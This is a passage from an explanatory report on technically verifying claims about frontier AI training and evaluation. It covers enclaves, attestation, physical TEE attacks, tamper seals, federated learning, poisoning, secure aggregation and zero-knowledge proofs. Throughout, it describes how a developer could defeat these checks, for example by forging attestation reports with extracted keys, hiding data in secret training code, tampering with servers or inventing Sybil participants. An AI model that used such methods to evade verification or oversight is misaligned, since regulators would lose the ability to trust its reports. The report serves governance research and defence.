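The first pilots with real institutions started even smaller. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a 2024 test that the non-profit worked on with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, using GPT-2, a public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset inside an H100 enclave. The test showed that the software worked, but neither side had confidential information at risk.

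In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a pilot with real secrets on both sides: Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and the evaluators' unpublished test prompts. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) explains that the evaluator can't see the weights and Google can't see the prompts. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), an independent organisation, used prompts on topics such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, taken from a reserve set that no model had processed. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own prompts about harmful content in the local context. Both tests used an H100 enclave in Google's cloud.

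A model and a test can safely share an enclave only if neither side's code can copy out the other side's secrets. But each side may also want to keep parts of its own code secret. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side hide those parts while a tool checks that they call only functions from an agreed list. These functions, such as adding two tables of numbers, can't send anything over a network. The evaluator then knows, without reading the other side's hidden code, that it can't leak the test questions.

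This didn't fully work in the Gemini pilot. Gemini relies on Google's own functions, which the team could neither open to inspection nor put on the list, and replacing them would have been too much work. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Outsiders also couldn't reproduce the individual builds of the underlying operating system, and Google's services signed and verified the attestation report. Google therefore owned the model, provided the cloud and formed part of the verification chain, even though the test was meant to keep the prompts secret from Google. The pilot shows that two organisations can carry out the whole procedure with material they care about, but AVERI still had to trust Google a good deal.

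Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review took more effort than the hardware. Standards might reduce this work. NIST, the American standards agency, is working with OpenMined on evaluations of this kind and plans to use the results for voluntary standards.

Evaluators may also want to study a model's internal activity instead of only reading its answers. The think tank Pour Demain has proposed an enclave that would let them record this activity and see how it changes when they intervene, while limiting what they can take out. Tinfoil (2026), a company whose enclave service Pour Demain used, says Pour Demain's brief shows that this is feasible.

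### Who reads the code

A measurement is useful only if the verifier knows which source code produced it. This can be hard to establish, because compiling the same source code twice often gives slightly different files, for example when the compiler inserts the current time. Developers can remove such differences to get a reproducible build, in which the same source code always compiles to an identical file. Anyone can then read the code, compile it and compare the resulting file's hash with the one the chip signed.

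A regulator can rebuild the software itself, ask an auditor to do it, or rely on several groups that do so independently. If the operator has substituted a different program, one honest group can expose it by publishing the mismatch.

However, a match only shows which source code is running, and someone still has to work out what that code does. NCC Group (2025), a security consultancy, reviewed Private AI Compute, a system Google built to run AI models on private data. The review took ten consultants 100 person-days, including 15 for a public summary, and did not cover the underlying platform, which is based on AMD's SEV-SNP. Any update to the software changes its measurement, so reviewers would have to check the changes before a verifier approves it. If a developer fixed a bug in the middle of a 54-day training run, the data centre would sit idle unless the review was quick.

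Frontier developers are unlikely to publish their training code. They could let a reviewer bound by confidentiality read it and tell the verifier which hash to accept. They could also use a design like that of Schnabl and colleagues, which runs secret model code in a sandbox so that it can't interfere with the public code that does the hashing and reporting.

For a training run, a sandbox would protect the public code's record of which data went in and which weights came out, but it wouldn't show what happened in between. The 1,000 forbidden papers from claim B would take up about 40 megabytes as plain text, and a developer could hide them in the secret training code. The hash of the declared dataset would still be correct, even though the model had also learned from the papers. The list of permitted functions wouldn't help, because training on hidden text requires the same functions as training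 on declared text. Someone therefore has to read the training code to check claims about training data.

Nobody outside the chip maker can rebuild the lowest layer, the processor's internal code and security firmware, because its source is closed. Trask and colleagues point out that this layer is the same for every customer, so an operator can't prepare a special version for one victim. The verifier has to trust the maker anyway, because every signature depends on the maker's key.

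## What attestation assumes about the chip maker and the machine's owner

Suppose the developer in the example gives the verifier an attestation report with the hashes of the approved training program, the declared dataset and the finished weights. The signature is valid, and someone the verifier trusts has read the program. The verifier can conclude that the weights came from that dataset only if five more conditions hold: the maker's signing keys are safe, the chip matches its design, its firmware is sound, nobody with physical access has interfered with the hardware, and the maker withdraws the certificates of compromised chips in time. A hospital that rents a cloud server can often take most of this for granted, but a regulator can't, because the company it is checking may own the building where the hardware is kept.

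### From a valid signature to a true claim

A valid signature shows only that someone used a key the maker had certified. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* points out that the signature looks the same whether the key is still in authorised hands or an attacker has extracted it. Anyone with an extracted key can sign any hash. A developer with one could report the hash of the declared dataset for a model that was also trained on the 1,000 papers in claim B. Reading the approved program wouldn't expose this, because the developer could sign the report without ever running that program. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, warns that hardware attacks and weak cryptography have undermined attestation before.

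The factory must also have built the chip as designed. A hidden change could let the owner alter the program after the chip has measured it, while the chip still signs reports as usual. Outsiders have little evidence either way beyond the maker's documents and the flaws that researchers happen to find. According to ANSSI, none of the main platforms had undergone evaluation under Common Criteria, the international scheme for certifying security products, and the scheme didn't yet have a profile for this kind of remote execution.

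Firmware is easier to repair than silicon, but it needs frequent repairs. Baker and colleagues cite a count by Intel of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential-computing and root-of-trust technologies. Makers can fix many such flaws with an update, and a verifier can reject reports from machines with old firmware. A flaw in the silicon remains until the owner replaces the chip.

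Cloud customers have another problem, because the provider often supplies the first software that runs inside the protected virtual machine. In October 2025, ANSSI found no cloud service that let customers check the machine's whole start-up sequence. A developer with its own servers can set up a sequence that outsiders can check in full, so in this one respect the regulator is better off than the hospital.

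Two attacks disclosed in 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, showed that someone with physical access to a server can defeat the memory protection of current TEEs. SecurityWeek reports that the TEE.fail researchers also broke Nvidia's GPU attestation, which relies on the CPU's.

Revocation is meant to limit the damage when one of the other premises fails. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, notes that somebody first has to report the compromised machine to the maker, which may then take a while to act. A developer that deliberately compromised its own machine won't report it. Revocation may also come too late for statements that people already rely on. Breckenridge, Fábrega and colleagues (2026), in *πCreds*, use a TEE to issue digital credentials and warn that a credential from a compromised TEE remains valid however briefly the compromise lasted. A verifier of a training run can protect itself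 a little by collecting the reports during the run, because someone who later steals a key can backdate a report but can't add it to the ones the verifier already holds.

### The hospital's cloud and the developer's own building

ANSSI distinguishes four kinds of attacker: another customer on the same server, an administrator of the host computer, someone with physical access, and the manufacturer or someone in its supply chain. Manufacturers designed confidential computing to defend against the first two. ANSSI thinks it makes their attacks harder but doesn't reliably stop a determined administrator.

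For the hospital, that covers most of the realistic danger. The cloud provider guards its data centres, would lose customers over a scandal, and has little to gain from one hospital's records. In a system by Breckenridge and colleagues, a language model inside a TEE reads someone's private documents and certifies a fact about that person, for example that their purchases show expertise in espresso machines. Breckenridge and colleagues also explicitly assume that the TEE is somewhere no attacker can touch it, such as a reputable provider's data centre. This is sensible, since neither the person who wants the credential nor the person who checks it can walk into the building.

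The developer in the example run may own the servers and, if it has broken a rule, has a strong motive to tamper with them. An attacker in the cloud usually wants to read the customer's secrets, but the developer already has the data and weights, so it would tamper with a server only to make a false report look genuine. The developer can also open its own server and call it maintenance, whereas a cloud provider that opened a rented server to spy on a customer would be betraying that customer.

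Intel and AMD both treat physical attacks as out of scope. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the new research doesn't change its earlier position, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same position as the reason for planning no mitigations. However, in December 2025 AMD released firmware updates for a different flaw that also requires physical access, even though its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* places that flaw outside the threat model too.

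The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that chip makers have moved towards TEEs with very little overhead, giving up resistance to physical attacks in exchange. Sakurai adds that an older consumer version of Intel's SGX resisted the kind of attack seen in 2025, but Intel discontinued it, partly for performance reasons. Most customers rent servers in guarded buildings, so this trade-off probably benefits them.

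Intel advises anyone who relies on attestation to understand how well the platforms they trust are physically protected. The hospital can follow this advice by choosing a provider with a good record. ANSSI goes further and tells users not to rely on confidential computing if the provider may be hostile, and instead to switch to a provider they trust or use their own hardware in a controlled place.

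The regulator can't switch to a more honest developer, because it has to check this developer's run. Moving the run to its own data centre wouldn't work either, because the developer would then have to trust the regulator with the weights.

In a middle case, the developer rents its servers from an independent cloud company. If that company has no stake in the training run, the regulator is almost in the hospital's position. The Gemini pilot didn't meet this condition, because Google ran the cloud itself. When one state is checking another's training, even an independent provider may have to obey its own government.

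*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a substantial gap between the attestation that companies sell today and attestation that could withstand an attack by a state with physical access to the machines. Ansari thinks the gap is narrowing, but that the second kind still requires research and development.

### Certificates for the place where a machine stands

A verifier worried about physical access to a machine would want to know where it is and who guards it, but remote attestation doesn't provide this information (*Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies*, 2025).

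TEE Anchor, which Sakurai published in September 2026, adds a second certificate that identifies the organisation housing the machine. Each processor with a TEE has a unique chip ID. The organisation reads this ID from data that the chip maker has signed, and issues its own certificate for it. The verifier checks the attestation report as usual, then compares the chip ID behind the report with the one in the organisation's certificate. If an attacker runs a genuine chip in a garage and presents a certificate copied from a bank's public list, the two IDs differ and the verifier rejects the report. The extra check takes about five milliseconds. If the bank sells or loses control of a machine, it can revoke that machine's certificate without waiting for the chip maker.

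The verifier has to trust both the chip maker and the organisation that holds the machines. Sakurai excludes attackers who can reach the organisation's machines or tamper with hardware before delivery, and makes the organisation responsible for physical security and purchasing. The hospital has to trust almost nothing new, since it already relied on the security of the provider's building. But if the developer certifies its own machines, the regulator learns only that the company it suspects controls them.

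Other schemes have the same weakness. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) proposes a signed statement that a particular Intel platform belongs to a named owner. *Mind the Gap* presents Data Center Execution Assurance, a protocol that combines the chip maker's root of trust with one from the data-centre operator.

A regulator would need the certificate to come from somebody other than the developer. In the Proof of Cloud Alliance, as Sakurai describes it, several independent organisations keep a joint register of chip IDs and locations. Members may have to see a machine in person, and a majority must approve each entry. Sakurai counts this effort as a drawback compared with TEE Anchor, but parties that distrust one another may well find it worthwhile. An inspectorate could also adopt TEE Anchor and certify only machines its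 own staff have examined, but it would then need some assurance that nobody opens them after the inspectors leave.

### Seals and visits

Ansari argues that hardware for governance doesn't have to be impossible to open, as long as nobody can open it without leaving a trace. His model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which combines accounts of declared nuclear material with inspections and remote surveillance. For AI, this would mean putting servers in tamper-evident enclosures and having inspectors look for signs of entry. Baker and colleagues suggest routine inspections of a random sample.

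Like random checks of training steps, random inspections of servers work well only if the developer has tampered in many places. Inspecting 300 of the 2,048 servers would very probably expose a developer that had opened 20 of them, but if only one had been opened, inspectors would have only a 15% chance of finding it. Opening one server might be enough, because a design for large runs might let one machine collect the hashes from all the others and sign for the whole run. Inspectors should check such a machine every time.

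Some proposals go beyond seals. In one version of the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), a separate "guarantee processor" sits in a tamper-proof enclosure and monitors everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. If someone breaks in, the device erases its secrets and can permanently disable itself by blowing tiny fuses. Ansari quotes the proposers' warning that early versions may have to compromise on security, and notes that nobody has published how much the extra processor would slow the AI chip.

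Seals require the verifier to trust the people who make and inspect the enclosures, and the developer to let outsiders into its data centre. Baker and colleagues point to nuclear arms control, where the host's representatives accompany inspectors at all times. Ansari considers physical inspection feasible today, though it takes a lot of labour and can't be continuous.

However, a seal only keeps a chip in the condition in which it arrived, so any back door added at the factory would remain.

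### Open designs and devices that both sides examine

OpenTitan and Caliptra are open-source designs for a root of trust, the small part of a chip that holds keys and checks firmware. Anyone can search these designs for mistakes, so the verifier no longer has to trust the designer. But the verifier still needs evidence that the factory followed the published design. Baker and colleagues propose that experts scan finished chips and compare the layout with the design files, but they list this comparison as an unsolved research problem. Until researchers solve it, an open design mostly shifts trust from the designer to the factory. The rest of the AI chip also remains proprietary.

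A separate monitoring device is much easier to examine than an AI chip such as the H100, which has about 80 billion transistors. Baker and colleagues therefore propose devices that both sides vet. The two sides would agree on one design, as simple as possible, and use it everywhere. Because the developer's side fears espionage, it would scan the devices, take some apart, watch their manufacture, and restrict what they can send out. The verifier would buy the parts through a supply chain it trusts and inspect the enclosures. The network device in the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues could be built this way.

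A similar arrangement works for the trusted clusters that repeat parts of a training run. The verifier supplies and operates the chips, while the developer controls the room around them and checks what leaves it. Each side relies on its own people for the property it cares about, so neither has to trust the other's chip maker for it.

Separate devices can monitor AI chips that are already in use, but only from outside, which makes the evidence less precise. Baker and colleagues think keeping margins of error small might require one device for every data-centre AI chip, or millions in total.

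### A root of trust in another country

Even with endorsements and seals, attestation still depends on the chip maker's key. The Swiss NCSC's *Technology brief* says that ordinary users of confidential computing must, in practice, trust the hardware supplier. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American, so most of the world must trust a foreign supplier and, to some extent, its government.

Suppose the United States and China agree on a compute limit, and an American developer presents reports signed with Intel's and Nvidia's keys. China has to consider that the American government might secretly force these companies to certify false keys. ANSSI says that confidential computing does not cover its fourth group of attackers, which includes state-level attackers and people with the power to coerce suppliers. The United States would have the same problem with a Chinese chip maker. Baker and colleagues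 list Huawei among the companies that have built or announced confidential computing for AI chips, but the United States would hardly accept Huawei's signature as proof of what a Chinese laboratory did.

If a Chinese developer used Nvidia chips, the chip maker would at least be outside the Chinese government's reach. But the chips would still be in a Chinese building, and China would worry about what else they might do. Some proposals for governing AI hardware let an authority disable chips remotely, and Ansari expects many states to find that concentration of power unacceptable.

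Even within one country, the chip maker may not be independent of the developer. Google designs AI chips and also trains models. If it trained a model on its own chips and signed the attestation reports with its own keys, a regulator would have little evidence beyond Google's own claims.

Baker and colleagues mention that a verifier might take over the right to approve a chip's firmware by having the maker's approval key revoked. This would remove the maker's control over updates, but the maker would still have built the chip.

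A regulator in a friendly country could reasonably accept an American chip maker's signature as one piece of evidence about a compute figure, since the maker would risk its worldwide business by forging reports for one customer. This reasoning is much weaker when a government might order the forgery and protect the company afterwards. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that international verification can't rest on any single firm's supply chain, and they are probably right in the case of a treaty between rivals.

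The states could instead have a new chip built for verification. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect this to take six to ten years, covering the specification, formal checks of the design, manufacturing, certification and installation across whole clusters. An open design would take longer because the states would first have to agree on it. A long estimate supports the authors' case for zero-knowledge proofs, so they have a reason to err on the high side. However, a separate estimate for on-chip mechanisms, cited by Ansari, is not much shorter, at five and a half to eight years. It includes 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide deployment.

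If work started in 2026, the six-to-ten-year estimate would put the new chips in place between 2032 and 2036. Replacing existing chips sooner would be expensive. Baker and colleagues put the price of 4 million H100s at $120 billion. But waiting could make new hardware features harder to impose, because states can do this most easily while a handful of companies make nearly all advanced chips. Ansari expects that period to last about as long as developing the new chips would take.

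## Federated learning and what it leaves unproved

In federated learning, several data holders train one model together while each keeps its data on its own machines. Google, Apple and Meta use it on phones, and hospitals use it to train on patient records. The method protects the data holders from the party that coordinates the training, but gives an outside verifier no evidence about how the training was done. Researchers have begun to add that evidence by having participants prove facts about their contributions or by running the coordinator's software on attested hardware.

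### One round of federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced the standard method, federated averaging. A coordinator repeats the following round many times:

1. It picks some of the data holders at random and sends them the current weights.
2. Each of them trains the model on its own data for a number of ordinary training steps.
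3. Each sends back its new weights, or just the change from the old ones, called the update.
4. The coordinator averages the results, with more influence for those who hold more data. The average becomes the new model.

Suppose hospitals A, B and C hold 100, 300 and 600 patient records and train a model with a single weight, which is now 20. After local training, A has a weight of 22, B has 19 and C has 21. The new weight is

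(100·22 + 300·19 + 600·21) / 1,000 = 20.5.

A plain average would give 20.67, because A's 100 records would count as much as C's 600.

Averaging the weights of neural networks doesn't always produce a useful network. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of digit-recognition models on 600 images each. The average of two models was bad when they had started from different random weights, but when they had started from the same weights, it did better on the full training set than either model alone. The coordinator therefore begins each round of federated averaging by sending everyone the same weights.

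Training for longer between averages cut communication rounds by a factor of 10 to 100. McMahan and colleagues expected phones to upload at 1 megabyte per second or less, so each round could be slow. Even at 1 megabyte per second, a phone would need more than nine days to send one full set of weights for the 405-billion-weight model in the example run.

In this scheme, the coordinator and every selected data holder see the complete weights. That may be fine for hospitals building a model together, but a frontier developer would be giving its most valuable secret to everyone who contributes data. The developer would gain little in return, because it usually has the training data already.

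### Secure aggregation with masks that cancel

The coordinator also sees each hospital's update. Secure aggregation prevents this by revealing only the sum of the updates. Bonawitz and colleagues published the best-known protocol, SecAgg, in 2017, and *LightSecAgg* (2021) explains it with a three-user example.

Suppose the updates are 2, 5 and −1. Each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number, or mask. A and B choose 10, A and C choose 4, and B and C choose 7. In each pair, one hospital adds the mask and the other subtracts it:

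```
A sends    2 + 10 + 4  =   16
B sends    5 − 10 + 7  =    2
C sends   −1 −  4 − 7  =  −12
                  sum  =    6
```

The coordinator receives 16, 2 and −12. Adding them cancels the masks and gives 6, the sum of the real updates. With masks as small as these, the coordinator could still guess roughly what each update was. Real systems therefore round the updates to whole numbers and let all results wrap around at a large number, such as 2^32 in *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026), so that a masked update looks completely random.

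If C loses its connection before sending anything, the coordinator gets 16 + 2 = 18 instead of 7, because nothing cancels the masks 4 and 7. To prepare for this, each hospital splits its secret key into shares and gives them to the others. The remaining hospitals then send the coordinator their shares of C's key, which it uses to recompute C's masks and remove them.

However, C's message may just be late. If −12 arrives after the coordinator has recomputed the masks, the coordinator can add 11 and read C's update. Each hospital therefore also adds a private mask to its update. The others may help the coordinator recover either C's key or C's private mask, but never both. Recomputing masks becomes a bottleneck when many users take part.

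The masks also can't protect a hospital if too many of the others collude. If A and B share their updates after learning the sum, they can subtract 2 and 5 from 6 to get C's update.

### What updates can reveal

A model update is calculated from the training data, so it may reveal some of that data. McMahan and colleagues give the example of a simple text model with one weight for each word in the dictionary. If someone trains it on their messages, only the weights for words they typed have nonzero gradients, so the update reveals which words they used.

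Numerical data can leak too. In the earlier example of a single training step, the input was 3, the error was 11 and the gradient was 33. Suppose the model also adds an adjustable constant to its prediction. The gradient for that constant is the error, 11. Anyone who sees both gradients can divide 33 by 11 to recover the input, 3.

Simple division no longer works with larger networks and many training examples, but an attacker can start from a random input and adjust it until it produces almost the same gradients. Eichner, Ramage and colleagues warn in *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) that a dishonest coordinator could learn a great deal about a participant from a single update. The sum of many updates is harder to attack, though McMahan and colleagues note that attacks are still possible.

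A coordinator can also get around secure aggregation with a Sybil attack, in which it invents participants. If it plays both A and C and submits 0 for each, the sum is B's update. B can't detect this because the protocol runs normally.

Differential privacy limits what the coordinator can learn this way, again through clipping and noise. With a clipping limit of 3, B's update of 5 shrinks to 3. The noise has to be large enough to hide a contribution of 3 whether there are three participants or a million. That much noise hardly affects the average of a million phones' updates, but it could be as large as the sum of three hospitals' updates. A small group of hospitals therefore loses a lot of accuracy if it hides each hospital's whole contribution.

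Who adds the noise also matters. The results become much less accurate if each phone adds enough to protect its own data, but if the coordinator adds it to the total instead, users have to trust the coordinator to do so. Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (2024) says that its phone keyboard has had formal differential privacy guarantees since 2022. But *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024) still lists verifying such guarantees on the server as a key challenge.

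### Poisoned updates

The participants also have to trust one another. A hospital could submit an update unrelated to its data, or exaggerate how much data it has. If A claims 9,100 records instead of 100, the new weight in the example rises from 20.5 to 21.85, close to A's own 22.

*End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes data poisoning, in which a participant trains on manipulated data, from model poisoning, in which the participant designs the update directly. The attacker may want to ruin the model or plant a backdoor.

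A simple defence is to limit the size of each update, but a harmful update can stay within the limit. Another is to replace the average with the median. If A sends a weight of 1,000 in the example, the weighted average rises to 118.3, but the median of the three weights is still 21. More elaborate defences exclude updates that look suspicious.

Lesaignoux and colleagues tested several defences on three small classification tasks with 20 or 30 participants, using six kinds of attack. They report how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost on average compared with training without an attack:

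| Defence | Average loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| FLAegis (their earlier method) | 1.8 points |
| Their new method | 2.7 points |
| Median | 2.8 points |
| Krum | 4.1 points |
| Lomar | 10.4 points |
| M3D-FL | 19.5 points |
| SafeFL | 21.9 points |

The averages hide large differences between attacks. On handwritten character recognition, SafeFL worked well against participants who trained on wrong labels, but three other attacks reduced accuracy from 83% to between roughly 7% and 15%. Krum did fairly well, but the researchers had to give it the number of attackers, which nobody would know in practice. The tests measured only overall accuracy, so they provide little evidence about backdoors, which can leave a model's ordinary behaviour almost unchanged.

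Defences like these compare individual updates, which secure aggregation hides to protect participants from a curious coordinator. This makes it harder to protect participants from one another. *SAFELearning* (2021) points out that an attacker can then submit any parameters it likes, and that the coordinator may have no test data to detect the damage.

### Why an outsider can't check the training

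Suppose a regulator obtains a complete record of the hospitals' round, including hospital C's message, which contains the weight 21 and the number 600. An honest hospital that trained on 600 records would send this message, but so could a hospital that also trained on forbidden documents, or one that trained on nothing and typed in 21. The protocol does not connect the message to any data or computation. With secure aggregation, the regulator would see even less.

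The three claims about the example run would be no easier to check if the developer had used federated learning:

- **Claim A, on computation:** The training steps take place on the participants' machines, and an update is the same size whether it took one pass over the data or a hundred. A developer might even spread a run over many sites to avoid notice.
- **Claim B, on excluded documents:** Several parties now hold the data, and the coordinator can't look at any of them. Each participant would have to search its own files, and the verifier would have to believe the answer.
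- **Claim C, on the served model:** The coordinator can train the model further after the last round without telling anyone.

Federated learning creates witnesses, which a developer training alone doesn't have. If ten independent hospitals each keep a hash of the model they received in every round, the coordinator can't easily invent a different history later. If the coordinator also published all the updates, anyone could recalculate the averages. This would be useful evidence about the coordinator, but it wouldn't show where the updates came from, and publishing them would give up much of the privacy the hospitals wanted. If one company controlled all the participants, there would be no independent witnesses.

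George, Mishra and Abidin (2026) write in *PoCoFL* that the problem arises because no party observes the whole process. The coordinator can't see the data, and the hospitals can't see how the coordinator combines their updates. They can agree on rules, but none can check that the others follow them.

### Testing a model on data that can't be pooled

Federated methods are much more useful to a regulator when the secret data belong to someone other than the company it is checking.

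A diagnostic model can perform worse at a new hospital than at those that supplied its training data, for example because the patients or imaging equipment differ. A regulator would therefore like to test a company's model on patients from many hospitals, but the hospitals may not be allowed to send their records elsewhere. In a federated evaluation, each hospital runs the model on its own patients and counts the errors. Suppose hospital A finds 12 errors in 100 cases, B finds 15 in 300, and C finds 42 in 600. With secure aggregation, the regulator learns the total of 69 errors in 1,000 cases, an error rate of 6.9%, without seeing patient records or any individual hospital's result.

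This avoids several of the problems with federated training. Each hospital sends a couple of numbers instead of millions, which gives an attacker far less to work with, although even evaluation results can leak private information. The regulator is checking an outcome claim, so it doesn't need to know how the company trained the model. Most importantly, the hospitals have little reason to lie for the company, because they treat patients with the model and want to know whether it works. They can also compare hashes of the model file to check that the company sent them all the same version.

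But the total can hide important differences between hospitals. In the example, the model is wrong in 12% of A's cases but only 5% of B's. The regulator could ask each hospital to prove that its error rate is below a limit without revealing the rate. *ZKP-FedEval* (2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs for this kind of threshold check. Running the model at the hospitals also gives them its weights, so a company that wants to keep the weights secret would need an enclave or other protection at each site.

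Google has a similar plan for Android's SafetyCore service, which supports features that warn users about unwanted content. The classifiers run on the phone so that Google doesn't see the content. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) describes the plan to measure how well these classifiers work across many phones while revealing only totals.

A regulator might also use secure aggregation to collect figures from AI companies, such as the total number of serious incidents. This would work less well, because each company would have a reason to underreport, and the total would not show which ones had.

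### Zero-knowledge proofs about updates

Hospitals will sometimes have to document both how they trained a model and how well it performs. George and colleagues point out that the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including those on training data and record keeping, apply to medical devices from 2 August 2028. Their system, PoCoFL, lets a group of hospitals agree on rules and prove they followed them.

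In the basic version, each hospital commits to its dataset and sends its update with a zero-knowledge proof of three facts: the update is tied to the committed dataset, the resulting model's loss on that dataset is below an agreed limit, and the hospital has stated the dataset's size correctly. The proof of size would stop hospital A from claiming 9,100 records when it has committed to 100. The coordinator then proves that it averaged the recorded updates correctly. An auditor can repeat all the checks later without access to patient data.

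George and colleagues tested PoCoFL on small images of handwritten digits, with five participants and a server with 32 virtual processors:

| What a participant proves | Time to prove | Time to check | Coordinator's proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss below a limit | 80 s | 0.9 s | 121 s |
| Little forgetting of earlier tasks | 542 s | 3.9 s | 569 s |
| Correct adaptation to local data | 640 s | 3.9 s | 524 s |

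These times are long for such a small task, especially since each proof covered only two to four images. If the time grew in proportion to the number of images, proving the loss on 600 images would take each hospital more than three hours per round.

The rules can help against poisoning. In a separate simulation without proofs, 100 participants trained for 100 rounds, and in two rounds 20% of them submitted a model that always answered "0". Excluding updates that broke the loss rule raised the final accuracy from 33.1% to 49.4%. Both figures are low, perhaps partly because each participant trained on only six new images per round.

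PoCoFL does not prove that a hospital carried out the local training. The loss rule checks only the result, so a hospital could produce the update in any way as long as the loss was low enough. The proof also does not show that the committed records are genuine. A hospital could invent 600 patients, commit to their records, and still produce a valid proof. The coordinator could also omit an update before recording the list that its proof covers, unless the hospitals use a public log.

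In the basic version, the updates are public, so they may leak data in the ways described above. Another version encrypts the updates and lets several servers jointly decrypt only their total. This version takes 2.5 seconds per participant and 31 seconds for the aggregation, but checks only the size of each update. A hospital that wants to hide its update from the coordinator therefore has to accept a much weaker check on the other hospitals.

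Lesaignoux and colleagues use proofs to check the coordinator's decisions about which updates to exclude. Their method compares the direction of each update with the combined direction of all of them. Suppose three participants send updates for two weights:

```
update      scaled to length 1     similarity to the sum (0.8, 0.6)
(3, 4)      (0.6, 0.8)              0.96
(4, 3)      (0.8, 0.6)              1.00
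(−3, −4)    (−0.6, −0.8)           −0.96
```

A similarity of 1 means two directions are the same, and −1 means they are opposite. With a threshold of 0.903, which the researchers used in their timing tests, the coordinator keeps the first two updates and averages them to (3.5, 3.5). It then proves that it calculated the similarities, applied the threshold and averaged the updates it kept correctly. The public can check this proof without learning which updates the coordinator excluded or how many.

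The researchers chose this rule partly because it mostly uses multiplications and comparisons, which are relatively easy to prove. FLAegis resisted poisoning slightly better but would be impractical to prove. Generating and checking the proofs takes minutes at the scale they tested, and the work grows with the number of weights and participants. The coordinator still sees every update in full.

A proof also can't show that the rule excludes the right updates. The method assumes that at most half of the participants are malicious, because otherwise the honest updates would look like the outliers.

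Some systems try to hide the waiting time. In *ZK-HybridFL* (2026), participants continue training while their computers generate proofs in the background. The total work stays the same, and a participant can still get away with submitting a trivially small or meaningless update.

### Google's attested aggregation

Trusted hardware can check the coordinator with much less computation. Eichner and colleagues designed a system for Google that works roughly as follows:

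1. A phone receives an encryption key from a key manager, a program that runs in a TEE. Before using the key, the phone checks the attestation and makes sure that the program is listed in a public log.
2. The phone encrypts its data and attaches an access policy. This policy states which programs may process the data, how often they may do so, and how much noise they must add.
3. The key manager gives the decryption key only to TEEs that run the listed programs.
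4. Those programs combine the data from many phones, clip each contribution, add the noise and release the result.

An independent non-profit runs the log and Google publishes the source code, so anyone can see which programs the phones would accept and rebuild those programs from source. Outsiders can therefore verify, without Google's cooperation, that the server adds the noise. The noise also helps against Sybil attacks, because it protects a user even if Google has invented all the other participants.

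But users still have to trust the hardware. Eichner and colleagues exclude physical attacks and side channels, although Google may run the servers itself. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) also assumes that the chip maker and the service operator don't collude. Phones could also require an independent auditor to approve the programs and access policies, but Eichner and colleagues report that the production system didn't yet use this option.

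Gascón and Raykova describe an additional layer of protection. Phones encrypt their data so that the server can add up the encrypted values, and small committees of phones help it decrypt only the total, with noise added. Each phone sends its data in a single message, so it doesn't have to stay online for several rounds as in earlier protocols. All of this runs inside a TEE, but someone who breaks into the TEE still shouldn't be able to read any single user's data.

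Google uses the TEE system to analyse how people use Pixel Recorder, an app that records and transcribes speech. A language model inside the TEE sorts the transcripts by topic, and Google learns only approximate totals. *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use* (Tandon, 2026) reports that the system uses a model with 4 billion weights, runs only on CPUs and handles up to about 100,000 inputs per batch. Models with more than 20 billion weights are still a challenge, and Google wants to add GPUs or its own AI chips.

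Other groups attest the coordinator in similar ways. *PAPAYA Federated Analytics Stack* (2024) describes phones that compare the hash of the server's program with a published hash before sending anything. *Private Computation Space* (2026) uses confidential virtual machines for agricultural data, because purely cryptographic methods would need too much computation.

Pixel Recorder's system computes statistics, but the same design could support training. Participants could upload encrypted data, and TEEs on the server could train much larger models than a phone can handle. Eichner and colleagues suggest that several organisations could also process their data centrally in TEEs instead of each training at its own site. The data would then leave the owners' machines, though only in encrypted form, and the evidence about training would come from attestation, as in PAL\*M. Owners who want to keep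 their data on site could run the training in TEEs there. *ExclaveFL* (Guo, Vaswani and colleagues, 2024) uses trusted execution to support verifiable claims about federated learning.

A regulator that wants to rely on published figures from such a system has to check more than privacy. According to Cheu and colleagues, the access policy doesn't specify exactly how the server processes each upload before adding up the results, because the privacy guarantee holds however this is done. Google supplies the language model's weights and instructions when the program runs. Suppose Google reported that 2% of transcripts mentioned self-harm. An outsider could verify that the calculation had protected users, but not what Google had asked the model to look for. Enough fake phones could also change the percentage, though the noise would still keep real users' data private. A regulator could ask Google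 to include the instructions and a hash of the weights in the access policy, but it would also need evidence that the phones were real.

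## Manual audits under confidentiality

In a manual audit, a few outsiders see the developer's secrets, promise to keep them confidential, and report their conclusions to everyone else. Most of the methods covered so far try to avoid showing those secrets to anyone. Human auditors can assess claims that are too vague for a proof or an attestation. But the verifier has to trust the auditors, and the auditors depend on what the developer shows them.

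### From the contract to the public report

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe how such audits should proceed. Brundage works at AVERI, the institute that tested Gemini inside an enclave. Applied to the three claims about the example run, an audit might go like this:

1. The auditor and the developer agree on the questions and on what would count as sufficient evidence. The auditor writes down its methods before it sees any results, so that it can't adjust the criteria to fit them.
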